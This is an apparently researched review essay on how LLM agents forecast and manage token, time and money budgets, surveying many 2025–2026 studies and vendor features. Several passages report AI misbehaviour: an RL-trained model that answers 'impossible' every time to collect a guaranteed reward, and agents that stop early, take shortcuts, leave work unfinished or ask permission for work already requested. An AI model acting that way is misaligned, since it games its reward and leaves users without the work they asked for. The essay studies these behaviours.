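Coverage can exceed the 47 per cent that Lin and colleagues describe as a cap. The same model covered about 90 to 97 per cent of cases in Sokoban when they taught it to give ranges extending 1,000 tokens either side of the true cost. Such wide ranges are of little use when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens, and their midpoints were typically off by about 170 per cent or more. But coverage also exceeded 47 per cent on two other tasks, with ranges precise enough to be useful. A model trained on Search-R1 reached 56.7 per cent with a typical error of 8.8 per cent, and one trained on the money budget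 in Warehouse reached 78.5 per cent with an error of 16.1 per cent. On SWE-bench, however, training produced no range that contained the true cost.

The reward formula also lowered coverage because, like the score, it favours narrow ranges. On Sokoban, the version with the highest reward covered only 27.9 per cent of cases, while the version that covered 47 per cent had a slightly lower reward.

Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning failed because, in the valid runs, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. A correct range earned up to 1.8 points and a correct "impossible" earned 0.2, but a model that rarely produces a correct range can reliably average 0.1 points by always answering "impossible".

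What the models learned also transferred poorly. In three tests on a different task, they kept 17 to 36 per cent of the reward they had earned on their training task. For example, when a model trained on Search-R1 was tested on Sokoban, its predicted ranges never contained the true cost. This suggests that training taught the models the typical costs of one task more than a general ability to forecast.

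### Predicting the cost of a coding task in advance

Users often want to know the cost before an agent starts. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested whether eight models could predict their own token use on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model four times on every task to measure its actual use. In separate sessions, they let the same model inspect the code and run existing tests, then asked it to estimate how many tokens a full repair would need.

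The models' estimates were only weakly correlated with their actual token use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for the output tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which means its estimates accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation between tasks. All eight models underestimated their use, most severely for input tokens.

Input tokens are hard to predict because the model reprocesses the entire conversation every round. Suppose each round adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation. Ten rounds then use 275,000 input tokens, and 20 rounds use 1.05 million. An agent that expects ten rounds and needs 20 will underestimate its input by almost a factor of four. Lin and colleagues count only the new tokens in each turn, so the optimism they found must have another cause.

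Bai and colleagues' prompt included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens. This could have anchored the models' estimates too low, so the team tested two of the models without the example. The underestimates became worse, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Part of the error is unavoidable. The most expensive of four runs on the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Even a forecast that matched a task's average cost exactly would often be far off for a single run.

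Apparent difficulty is also a poor predictor of what an agent will spend. Human experts' ratings of how long a repair would take were only modestly related to the tokens the agents used. Models may also be judging by apparent difficulty. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models which of two tasks would take them longer, using pairs in which the task that looked more complex was not reliably the slower one. The models did no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

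Forecasting can also use more tokens than the task itself. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6 per cent as many on the estimate as on the task and achieved a similar, moderate accuracy. Forecasts with that accuracy aren't precise enough to use for quoting a price.

All eight models used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved, which fits the late alarms in *BAGEN*. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models keep rereading files and trying again because they can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task.

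### Newer models

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4, for ranges that should contain the true token use 90 per cent of the time. Ranges given before a task began contained the true figure in 52.7 per cent of cases, and those given during the run did so in 77.0 per cent. Because the confidence level was explicit, a low hit rate here does show overconfidence.

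The team compared the models with a small statistical program trained on records of earlier runs. Its ranges contained the true figure 82.0 per cent of the time at the start and 91.2 per cent during the run, partly because they were wider. For GPT-5.4 on software repairs, the average errors were:

| | Before the start | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's own forecast | 152,000 tokens | 126,000 tokens |
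| Trained program | 144,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |

Before the run started, the program's forecasts were only slightly better than GPT-5.4's. During the run they were much better, though the program had only simple information such as the size of the last call, the number of items left in the agent's plan, and the number of calls that had brought no progress. GPT-5.4 had access to the same record but evidently used it less well.

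The program had one advantage in this comparison, because it had seen how much similar runs spent and the model had not. When the team tried the program on a new type of task without any examples, its error during the run was 47 per cent higher than the agents' own forecasting error. With 20 examples of the new type, its error was 15 per cent lower. Knowing how much similar runs typically spend seems to matter a great deal, and a harness could easily give an agent this information.

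The newest models with published forecasts predicted time instead of tokens. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them in separate runs with no time limit.

| | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | Factor of 2.6 |
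| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | Factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | Factor of 3.8 |

These three models mostly overestimated the time they would need, the opposite of the bias in the token studies. The newer models may still underestimate their token use, because time also depends on how fast the provider's computers run the model. A model could therefore predict too few tokens and still predict too many minutes. There appears to be no published test of these models' token forecasts, but the size of their errors on time suggests that forecasting remains difficult for them.

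The same study shows that forecasting and acting on a budget are different skills. When the prompt told GPT-6 Astra how long to work, the model's working time was typically off by a factor of only 1.18. The agent can check a clock while it works towards a given time, but it can't look up how long an unfinished task will take.

### Forecasts that never affect the run

None of these forecasting tests required an agent to act on its own forecast. Lin and colleagues say the recorded runs in *BAGEN* had no budget, although their appendix lists token limits for the Sokoban and Search-R1 agents. Either way, the agents did not have to change their plans when a forecast exceeded the remaining budget.

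The test judges a forecast against what the agent used in one recorded run, which may be far more than the task required. Suppose an agent has 1,000 tokens left and would normally use 1,500 to finish. The test treats "impossible" as the right answer, but an agent that noticed the shortage might skip a check, take a shorter route and finish using 900. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts its usual behaviour, which a budget-aware agent should be able to change when its budget is short.

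Scoring forecasts against a single recorded continuation also makes some good forecasts look bad. If an agent continued ten times from the same point and used between 600 and 2,000 tokens each time, a sensible forecast range could miss the one result the team recorded. Running the agent several times from the same point would show how much of the error comes from the forecaster and how much from chance.

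An experimenter could test whether an agent uses its forecast by pausing a run, asking the agent how much more it will need, and then letting copies of it continue, some with a limit well above the forecast and others with a limit well below it. If the agent uses its forecast, only the copies with the lower limit would look for a plan that uses less, or stop.

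## How agents use budgets in long runs and deployed products

In ordinary long runs, an agent has to check its budget, plan how to use it and decide when to stop, without anyone pausing it to ask how much more it will need. Records of such runs show that agents sometimes use too much and sometimes stop too early, but they seldom show why. An agent that ran out of tokens may have lost track of how many it had left or underestimated how many one large step would take. It may also have already saved a good answer and had nothing to lose by continuing.

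### Millions of items on 5 million tokens

Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave agents far more work than they could do item by item. One task was to extract a stated attribute, such as the material, from each of 4.8 million product listings. The others were to judge how well a product matched a shopper's search in 2.6 million cases and to estimate whether a language model had written each of 5.6 million documents. Each agent had ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached input tokens counting a tenth.

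Asking Claude Opus 5 about every item in the search task would have cost roughly $17,000. The agent therefore had to build something cheaper, such as a program or a small trained model, and run it on all the items. It could label examples by calling its own model, but those calls counted against the same budget.

The prompt listed one tool for checking the token budget and another for checking the time. It included instructions to use both regularly and a warning that the harness would stop the run when either budget ran out. It did not include the 5 million figure, so the agent had to look up its budget instead of seeing a counter at each step.

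Ten models attempted each task twice, for a total of 60 runs. The agents ended 39 runs voluntarily, and the harness cut off the other 21 at the token cap. Eight of those 21 had not delivered the required answer file. The other 13 had, so being cut off was not necessarily a mistake, since unused tokens had no value.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight failures to deliver. In one run, it noted that it should watch the budget, then launched a script to label thousands of listings and ran out soon after. Tracking alone could not have prevented this, because a single command can use much of the budget before the agent gets another turn. The agent needed to forecast the script's token use, which it could have done roughly by labelling ten listings, checking the budget and multiplying. For comparison, the cheaper model GLM 5.3 Flash could label only about 12,800 listings with the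 entire 5 million tokens.

### Removing the cap

Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 cut-off runs with the same instructions but didn't stop them at the cap. They recalculated each model's average over its two runs per task. The table shows the largest gains they describe and one small gain. An agent that delivers nothing scores 0.5 on detecting AI text and 0 on extracting attributes.

| | With the cap | After the reruns | Share of the model's item-by-item score |
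|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI text | 0.713 | 0.929 | Over 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI text | 0.500 | 0.800 | About 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting attributes | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, matching searches | 0.198 | 0.272 | About 49% |

Opus 5's improvement probably had little to do with needing more tokens. One of its two original runs scored 0.925 within the cap, so the other must have scored about 0.50, the score for delivering nothing. The rerun that replaced the failed run scored about 0.93, hardly better than the run that finished within the cap. Five million tokens were evidently enough for this task if the agent managed them well.

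The comparison also lacks a control. The team reran only the runs that had been cut off, and some of those would probably have gone better on a second attempt even with the cap in place.

The cap was not the main problem for most agents. Originally, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieved when it answered items one at a time, and 47 still did after the reruns.

Some agents ended their runs early for reasons unrelated to the budget. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened an input file and saw the first 49 lines and a notice that the output was truncated. It concluded that there were only 49 items, answered those, and finished with about 4.95 million tokens left. In one of its two attempts at extracting attributes, Claude Sonnet 5 ran a small ready-made model over all the listings without training it, and used only 1 million tokens. It scored 0.113, compared with 0.444 when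 it answered listings one at a time. It could have used the other 4 million tokens to label training examples.

A fixed plan would often have done better than the agents' own decisions. The team wrote a script that spent all 5 million tokens on labels from GLM 5.3 Flash and trained two small models on those labels. The better model beat 31 of the 60 agent runs.

### When agents choose how long to explore

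*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on discovering hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, the agent walks around a grid and works out how five letters affect its score and energy. In another, it enters pairs of letter sequences and infers the five rules that transform them. In the last, it crosses alien organisms to learn how they inherit their traits. The agent can submit its conclusions only once.

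In early trials, some models submitted too soon and others too late, so the team ran every model in two ways. With *fixed steps*, the agent had to carry out exactly 50 experiments (25 in the genetics environment) before it could submit. With *free steps*, it could submit whenever it chose. The table shows the average number of tool calls with fixed steps, then free steps. Tool calls include taking notes and running code, which don't count as steps.

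| | Grid | Sequences | Genetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 → 110 | 93 → 22 | 71 → 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 → 72 | 85 → 23 | 69 → 33 |
| GLM-4.5 | 88 → 91 | 54 → 18 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 85 → 63 | 67 → 18 | 54 → 41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89 → 138 | 99 → 25 | 66 → 17 |

(The published fixed-step figure for GLM-4.5 in genetics is identical to its figure for the grid, apparently by mistake.)

When free to stop, every model made only a quarter to a third as many calls in the sequence task, the hardest of the three, but Qwen made over 50% more calls in the grid task. Whether an agent stops early therefore depends on the task as well as the model. A shrinking budget can't explain the early submissions, because these agents had no limit on experiments.

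Stopping early did not always lower the score. Qwen lost 6.4 points out of 100 on the sequences, but DeepSeek scored slightly higher in genetics with a sixth of the calls. Gemini gained about four points on both the grid and genetics. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed number of steps was too small for Gemini to explore properly. That explanation fits the table poorly, because Gemini made fewer tool calls when it was free to continue.

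UltraHorizon also tested GLM-4.5 with budgets of between 25 and 150 steps, running it 32 times at each setting. Its score on the grid peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. On the sequences it never scored above 4.1, and in genetics it did best with only 25 steps. Long runs may have hurt partly because the harness kept only the latest 200 messages, so the agent could lose early results it hadn't written down. UltraHorizon got better results by clearing the history when it grew too long and having the agent reread its notes.

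### What more evaluations bought

Allowing more evaluations helped on some tasks in *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), where a coding agent improves another agent by rewriting its prompts, tools and program. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 try to improve an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. Each evaluation tested the current version on a full set of 46 to 100 test cases. The team set budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 evaluations and ran each budget three times on each task.

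- On a simulated retail help desk, the share of cases solved rose with every increase in budget, from 41 per cent with 2 evaluations to 53 per cent with 32.
- On GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps and tools to answer, it rose from 11.9 per cent with 2 evaluations to 19.5 per cent with 8, levelled off, and was 17.0 per cent with 32.
- On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it stayed between 60 and 63 per cent at every budget, and on a set of mathematics problems it stayed between 89.0 and 89.7 per cent.

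Ursekar and colleagues attribute the decline on GAIA to longer runs drifting towards small edits of the prompt. They may be right, but the decline is about two of 87 questions, averaged over three runs. They attribute the flat results to the limits of GPT-4.1 mini, which began at 87 per cent in mathematics and so had little room to improve there.

In the main experiments, with 8 evaluations, the coding agent tried the most varied changes first and then mostly edited prompts. That looks like exploring early and exploiting later, but the agent may have fallen back on prompt edits after its bolder changes failed.

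### Budget displays in Claude models

Companies that sell models can build a budget display into the product. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's interface for developers adds one automatically for Claude Haiku 4.5 and for Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic no longer offers on its own platforms. The display tracks the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can work with at once. It gives the total of 200,000 tokens at the start, and after every tool call it adds a line such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". Newer Claude models don't receive these messages. (An older list in Anthropic's general prompting guide also includes Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.)

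For many newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, developers can instead switch on a countdown for a whole task, as described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*. The developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and the model repeatedly receives the number left. The countdown includes the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers, but counts each piece of text only once. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget, reads a 2,800-token tool result and writes another 4,000 tokens, it has 88,200 left.

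The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action. The feature is still in beta and isn't available in Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. Anthropic says the model uses the countdown to pace itself and finish in an orderly way, but gives no measurements of the effect. It advises developers to record how much similar tasks use before they choose a total. The developer therefore estimates how much the task will need, the software tracks use, and the model only has to act on the remaining budget it is shown.

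Other software both displays a limit and enforces it. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown* describes a program for coordinating agents that begins every message with the tokens, dollars and steps left. The program shuts down any agent that exceeds its budget, so the countdown gives the agent a chance to finish first.

### Stopping early because of a countdown

A countdown can also make a model stop too soon. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how Sonnet 4.5 behaved in Cognition's coding agent, Devin. As the model approached the limit of its context window, it summarised its progress and hurried to close tasks. It sometimes took shortcuts or left work unfinished even when plenty of room remained. Cognition calls this "context anxiety", though it observed only the model's behaviour.

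Instructions at the start of the prompt were not enough to stop this, so the team repeated them at the end. The team also switched on a version of the model with a 1-million-token window but limited actual use to 200,000 tokens, and the model then worked normally.

This comes close to the missing experiment with a false counter. The real limit stayed at 200,000 tokens, but the model's behaviour changed when it had reason to act as though it had five times as many. This suggests that the apparent remaining budget caused the early stopping. However, Cognition published no success rates or number of runs, and the larger window might have changed something else about the model. The team also found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and stated its estimates very precisely. This is odd because the model receives the exact number after every tool call, and Cognition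 doesn't explain it.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes similar behaviour in a later model, which in very long sessions occasionally suggests a new session, offers to hand the work over, or cuts its own work short. This happens most often when the harness shows a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic calls such cases rare and advises developers to hide the count where possible, or else to tell the model that it has "ample context remaining". However, Anthropic recommends the countdown for whole tasks, which Fable 5 also supports, as a way to help the model pace its work.

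Some early stops in long sessions seem to come largely from the model waiting for a user to reply, rather than from concern about the budget. Fable 5 and its successor sometimes announce the next step without taking it, or ask permission for work the user has already requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends instructions that include not stopping because a session is long, but much of their effect comes from the opening sentences, which tell the model that nobody is watching and that questions will block the work.

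### What happens at zero

In *Agent in a Bottle*, harmful budget overruns occurred when the harness enforced a hard stop, the agent had to look up its own budget, and it had not yet saved an answer. Some actions could also use a large, unknown share of the budget. Agents can use even more when they recognise failure late, as in the coding runs where they used the most tokens on tasks that no model solved.

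Early stopping has more varied causes. Agents stopped early when they misjudged the size of the task, decided they had explored enough, waited for a user, or saw a countdown in a long session. The search agents that left most of their tool calls unused also count as stopping early, though some may already have had their answer.

A countdown can reduce overspending but still make an agent stop early, because the agent can't tell from the number what will happen at zero. Suppose 10,000 tokens are left. If the harness will then end the run, the agent should save its answer immediately. If the harness will summarise the conversation and let the agent continue, the agent should save its notes and keep working. If the budget is advisory, the agent should finish the current step and report.

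Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction telling the model that the harness will compress its context automatically near the limit, so it should save its progress and continue. The reassurance suggested for Fable 5 instead tells the model to disregard the count. If a developer leaves that sentence in the prompt for a whole session, it will still tell the model that it has ample context when hardly any is left.

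## Building the budget in by training or by an outer algorithm

A countdown shows a model how much of its budget remains, but the model must still work out how to act on that information. A developer who doesn't want to rely on this can train the model on tasks where exceeding the budget lowers its reward, so that it learns to respond to the budget. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged and have an outer program track resource use, compare plans and block actions.

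The best argument for training is that it can teach responses nobody has written down, such as which check to skip when tokens are running low. A trained model also needs no separate planner. But training takes data and computing time, and its effects may not carry over to other tasks or resources. An outer program can guarantee a hard limit, and it works with any model, even after prices change. However, it needs extra computation while the agent works, and its decisions depend on the accuracy of its estimates.

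### A router that learns when to pay for the larger model

*SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) trains a router that sends each message in a conversation to either a small or a large Llama model (8 or 70 billion parameters). The router is a small neural network and doesn't reason in words. Its input is 384 numbers that summarise the conversation and one number for the share of the budget left.

The router chooses between a small and a large model at each turn of a conversation, which has up to four turns. Each token from the large model costs ten times as much as one from the small model, and a session that runs out of budget is "bankrupt". To create training data, the team started from 10,000 opening questions, had both models answer at every turn, and simulated the user's replies. They then replayed the records under five budgets and marked where each session would have gone bankrupt.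 The router was trained on these records with a reward for good answers and a large penalty for bankruptcy.

The trained router was about 13 percentage points more likely to choose the large model with a full budget than with an almost empty one (a slope of 0.13). A second network of the same design received the same inputs but was trained only to imitate the recorded choices. Its slope was 0.02, so receiving the budget as an input doesn't ensure that a system uses it.

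The recorded choices gave the imitation learner almost no examples of good budgeting, though. Both models answered at every turn, so the large model accounts for half of the choices by design, and the replays attached different budgets to the same choices. Only the bankruptcy penalty connected the budget to what the router should do. An imitation learner might do better with records of people who budget well.

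The table shows results for a budget of 5,000. The user can add a cost penalty to make the router favour the small model without retraining it.

| Router | Bankrupt sessions | Turns given to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learner | 31.8% | 47.6% |
| Trained router, no cost penalty | 24.3% | 39.3% |
| Trained without the budget, no cost penalty | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| Trained router, penalty of 0.0001 | 7.2% | 5.6% |
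| Trained without the budget, penalty of 0.0005 | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| Hand-written rule | 0.1% | 57.4% |

Removing the budget from the router's input raised bankruptcies from 24.3 to 34.1 per cent when there was no cost penalty. Xu and colleagues conclude that the budget input is essential. But the router without it also used the large model much more, which alone would cause more bankruptcies. When both routers had bankruptcy rates of about 7.5 per cent, the one without the budget input used the large model twice as often. The slopes show that the trained router responds to its budget, but this comparison gives little reason to think it responds well.

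The hand-written rule is harder to reconcile with the paper's claim that SeqRoute strictly dominates such heuristics. The rule uses the large model whenever the remaining budget divided by the remaining turns is enough for a large-model turn. With the paper's estimates of 188 units for a small-model turn and 2,000 for a large-model turn, it would use the small model twice and then the large model twice. With one division, the rule saves budget for later turns, which is what Xu and colleagues wanted their router to learn. SeqRoute uses less of the budget, but it comes close to the rule's safety only by almost never using the large model.

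It is unclear how much the large model's answers were worth, because the paper reports negative quality scores even for routers that almost never go bankrupt. Such scores are impossible for those routers under its reward formula.

The form of the budget input matters too. When the router received the logarithm of the remaining budget instead of the budget itself, it used the large model on 94 per cent of turns and ran out of budget in 65 per cent of sessions.

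### Training the language model itself

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model that does the task. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing code over several turns, and on a simple grid world. Every turn, the prompt included the total and remaining budget in tokens, tool calls or steps.

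One of their baselines works like a language-model version of the imitation learner. It was trained with the same budget text but rewarded only for solving the task. Models whose reward also penalised overspending solved substantially more tasks within budget, and they stayed within budget more often when it was not enforced. The gains extended to budgets not used in training and, for step budgets, to a different benchmark without retraining.

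The team compared eleven training objectives. The details of the penalty change what an agent should do when it is likely to fail. Suppose an agent has almost used up its budget. If it continues, it has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in time and will otherwise overspend. If it stops, it fails within budget and earns 0.

- If overspending also earns 0, continuing is worth 0.1 on average, so the agent should continue.
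- If overspending earns −1, continuing is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the agent should stop.

In the experiments, the fixed penalty of −1 generally produced the best compliance with the budget, but a penalty that grew smoothly with the amount of overspending most often produced the most successes within budget. A developer therefore has to decide before training how bad an overrun is.

These models still relied on the harness to count. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that dependence with a method called AnySearch. They trained small models to answer questions with at most five searches. In the first phase, they showed the model a budget counter at the start of each turn and prompted it to consider whether another search was worthwhile. In the second, they gave it only the total budget at the start, so it had to keep count itself, as it would in use.

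With Qwen2.5-7B and five searches allowed, AnySearch answered 43.1 per cent of questions correctly, averaged over seven benchmarks. The best of the other trained search agents reached 40.3 per cent, and the prompted method BATS reached 22.7 per cent on the same small model. A model that kept the counter throughout training did noticeably worse without it. After the full two-phase training, restoring the counter did not help, so the model trained this way seems to have learned to track its searches on its own, though counting a handful of searches in a visible conversation is easy.

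The evidence that AnySearch adapts to its budget is weaker. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, the published accuracy and the number of correct answers per search imply about 1.1 searches per question, even with six allowed, so the limit can't have mattered much on most questions. The reward encouraged the model to search less, because a correct answer earned more when more of the budget was left. In effect, the team trained the model with both a penalty for searching and a hard limit. On one benchmark, the extra reward also raised accuracy from 34.8 to 37.5 per cent, so the model wasn't simply stopping too early.

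Neither study shows that one trained model can manage every kind of budget. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate model for each environment and resource, and Sun and colleagues counted only searches. Lin and colleagues found that their trained forecasts transferred poorly between tasks, and they left the use of such forecasts in an agent's decisions to future work.

### A search tree that narrows as the budget shrinks

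*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts a search algorithm around the model without training the model further. The method, budget-aware value tree search, answers questions that require several web-style searches. It keeps a tree of partly finished lines of enquiry and decides at each step which to continue.

1. The program calculates the share of tool calls left and the share of tokens left, and takes the smaller as $r$.
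2. It picks a branch at random, with better branches more likely. If branch $i$ has value $V_i$, its probability is proportional to $V_i^{1/r}$.
3. The language model takes one action on that branch, usually a search.
4. The same model, with a different prompt, judges how much the action helped. The program adds this change to the branch's value, which runs from 0.1 to 1.
5. If the value has reached 0.8, the program tells the model to answer. If the action helped but the value is still lower, it tells the model to go deeper, and otherwise to try a different approach.

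The search continues until the budget runs out, and the program then returns the answer with the highest value. If the search has found no answer when the tool calls have been used up or only a fifth of the tokens remain, the program makes the model answer from the best branch.

The exponent $1/r$ makes the search narrower over time. Suppose there are two branches, with values of 0.8 and 0.4.

| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of picking the better branch |
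|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
| 20% | 5 | 97% |
| 5% | 20 | Almost 100% |

Li and colleagues compared this with running independent attempts until the budget ran out and taking the most common answer. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on four benchmarks.

| | Independent attempts, 5 calls | Independent attempts, 20 calls | Value tree, 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
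| gpt-oss-20b | 19.4% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9% | 29.3% | 38.6% |

With a quarter of the budget, the tree did at least as well as the baseline. But some of its advantage may come from the forced answer, because gpt-oss-20b had only 2,000 tokens at the smallest budget and the baseline's vote counted only finished attempts.

In a test with 10 calls, gpt-oss-20b scored 26.8 per cent with independent attempts and 21.5 per cent with a tree that picked branches at random. Adding the value estimates raised the tree's score to 30.9 per cent, and adding the budget exponent raised it to 38.8 per cent. The second gain may have little to do with adjusting to the remaining budget, because the exponent is never below 1 and so also makes the search greedier overall. A constant exponent of 3 might have done as well, but Li and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

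They criticise the upper confidence bound for assuming an unlimited horizon. Their own rule responds to the budget but, like the advice in Budget Tracker, it uses the share left instead of the number of calls left. With one call left, the exponent is 2 if the budget was two calls and 20 if it was 20. Given the same two branches, the first search would pick the weaker one a fifth of the time and the second almost never.

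The paper also proves that, with a large enough budget, the agent will very probably reach the score at which it answers. The proof assumes that some branch makes steady progress, and it concerns the model's own scores, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Scoring every step also uses tokens. This matters little when searches are expensive, and Li and colleagues estimate that searches make up over 90 per cent of the cost of answering a question.

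### Checking a plan against its price

INTENT, the planner in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, is for tools that differ in price. The agent proposes each call, and INTENT approves or rejects it.

To decide, INTENT simulates the rest of the agent's plan. A small language model generates a plausible result for each call, assuming that the call works, and the agent continues from that result until it is ready to answer. A second model estimates the probability that each call will return what the agent needs. INTENT divides the price of each call by this probability, because an agent whose call fails tends to try again. It then adds up the adjusted prices, halves the total to avoid being too cautious, and compares it with the remaining budget. If the plan is too expensive, the agent receives the list of predicted calls and has to revise its plan.

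One task asked for four kinds of financial data about Google, with a budget of 50 credits. An agent that had the prices and its remaining budget in the prompt spent 38 credits on a cash-flow tool. It then noted that it would use its "remaining 12 credits" for the balance sheet, which cost 23. The agent had tracked its budget correctly but failed to recognise that 12 credits were too few.

With INTENT, the agent proposed the same cash-flow tool. INTENT estimated its chance of success at 35 per cent, which raised its expected cost to about 109 credits. Adding a later call for 11 credits brought the expected total to about 121. Half of that is still over 50, so INTENT rejected the tool. The agent next proposed a tool for 7 credits, which INTENT also rejected because it estimated only a 2 per cent chance of success. The third proposal cost 9 credits, passed the check and worked.

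The team tested INTENT on 765 tasks with random prices. A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within budget.

| Tasks solved | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| BATS, with a hard limit | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| Tree search that drops unaffordable branches | 44.9% | 57.2% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% |

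With prices and spending in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini exceeded the budget on 32.8 per cent of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4 per cent. Preventing those overruns can't account for all of INTENT's gain with GPT-5 nano, because the prompted agent would have solved only 60.9 per cent of tasks even if it had solved every one on which it overspent. At least 15 percentage points of the gain must have come from choosing better tools or using them better.

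Much of INTENT's advantage may come from information the prompted agent lacked. The team trained INTENT's success estimates on tens of thousands of records of tool use, so the estimates were a good guide to which tools tend to fail. With GPT-4.1 mini, replacing them with each tool's past success rate lowered the score only from 63.8 to 62.7 per cent. Checking only the next call, without simulating the rest of the plan, still gave 60.2 per cent. A developer could get most of the benefit from a table of success rates and a simple check of the next call.

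INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the agent with prices in its prompt. It uses these extra tokens to spend less on tools, which makes sense only if the tools are expensive enough.

The paper argues against training budget awareness into the agent, because tools and prices change and retraining a large model each time would be too expensive. This is a good objection to training on particular prices, but it is less convincing against training a model to respond to a numerical budget in the prompt. Lamb and colleagues' models did this even for budgets that were not in their training data.

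### Giving the model the probabilities

In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), a separate estimator supplies probabilities to the language model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons about them and decides when to stop exploring.

Their simplest task has three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The model can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one first. Every check multiplies the final prize by a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose the probabilities are 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04, and the discount is 0.2. Guessing the likeliest box is worth 0.68. Checking it first is worth

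$$0.2\times(0.68+0.32\times0.875)=0.192$$

because if that box is empty, the next guess has an 87.5 per cent chance of being right. The model should guess immediately. With a discount of 0.9, the same check would be worth 0.87, and the model should check first. Ding and colleagues calculated the best policy by dynamic programming, which is easy with three boxes.

| | Games that matched the best policy | Average reward |
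|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Reasoning, no probabilities | 23% | 0.476 |
| Neither | 11% | 0.441 |

A small model that was given the probabilities and allowed to reason before choosing earned 96 per cent of the best possible reward. The fairest comparison is with the version that had the same probabilities but couldn't reason first, which matched the best policy in only 20 per cent of games. The low score without the probabilities is less informative, because nobody could reliably find the best choice without them. The result also suggests caution about the early bandit studies, in which models often had to choose without reasoning.

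The gains were much smaller on realistic tasks. In the second task, the model could answer a factual question from memory or retrieve a text first, which reduced the reward. If retrieval leads to a correct answer 58 per cent of the time and halves the reward, its expected reward is 0.29, so the model should retrieve only if its chance of answering correctly from memory is lower. The model's confidence was a very poor estimate of this chance, so the team rescaled it using past questions. With the rescaled figure in the prompt, the average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. Always retrieving earned 0.213 and never retrieving earned 0.226.

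In the third task, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or write code based on a guess, and each action discounted the reward. A small predictor estimated the likely format from the file's name. For this task, Ding and colleagues also trained the model with reinforcement learning.

| Average reward | Without the probabilities | With the probabilities |
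|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| After training | 0.259 | 0.268 |

Training helped more than the probabilities did, but training alone didn't make the model respond to costs. Without the probabilities, the trained model always ran a test before writing code, whether code cost half as much as a test or four times as much. With them, it sometimes wrote code first, and did so less often when code cost more relative to a test.

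A simple rule would have done about as well as the trained model with probabilities. When the penalty for code was at most twice the penalty for a test, the model was not significantly better than a fixed policy of using the most likely format and writing code first. When the penalty for code was four times as large, the model was no better than always testing first. When the team replaced the probabilities with confident but wrong ones, the reward fell to 0.203, lower than with neither training nor probabilities.

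These tasks test reasoning about the discount each action incurs, but they don't require the model to track a shrinking budget. Earlier discounts reduce the value of every remaining option by the same factor, so they don't affect which option is best and the model can ignore them. Under a hard cap, it would also have to consider how many actions it had left.

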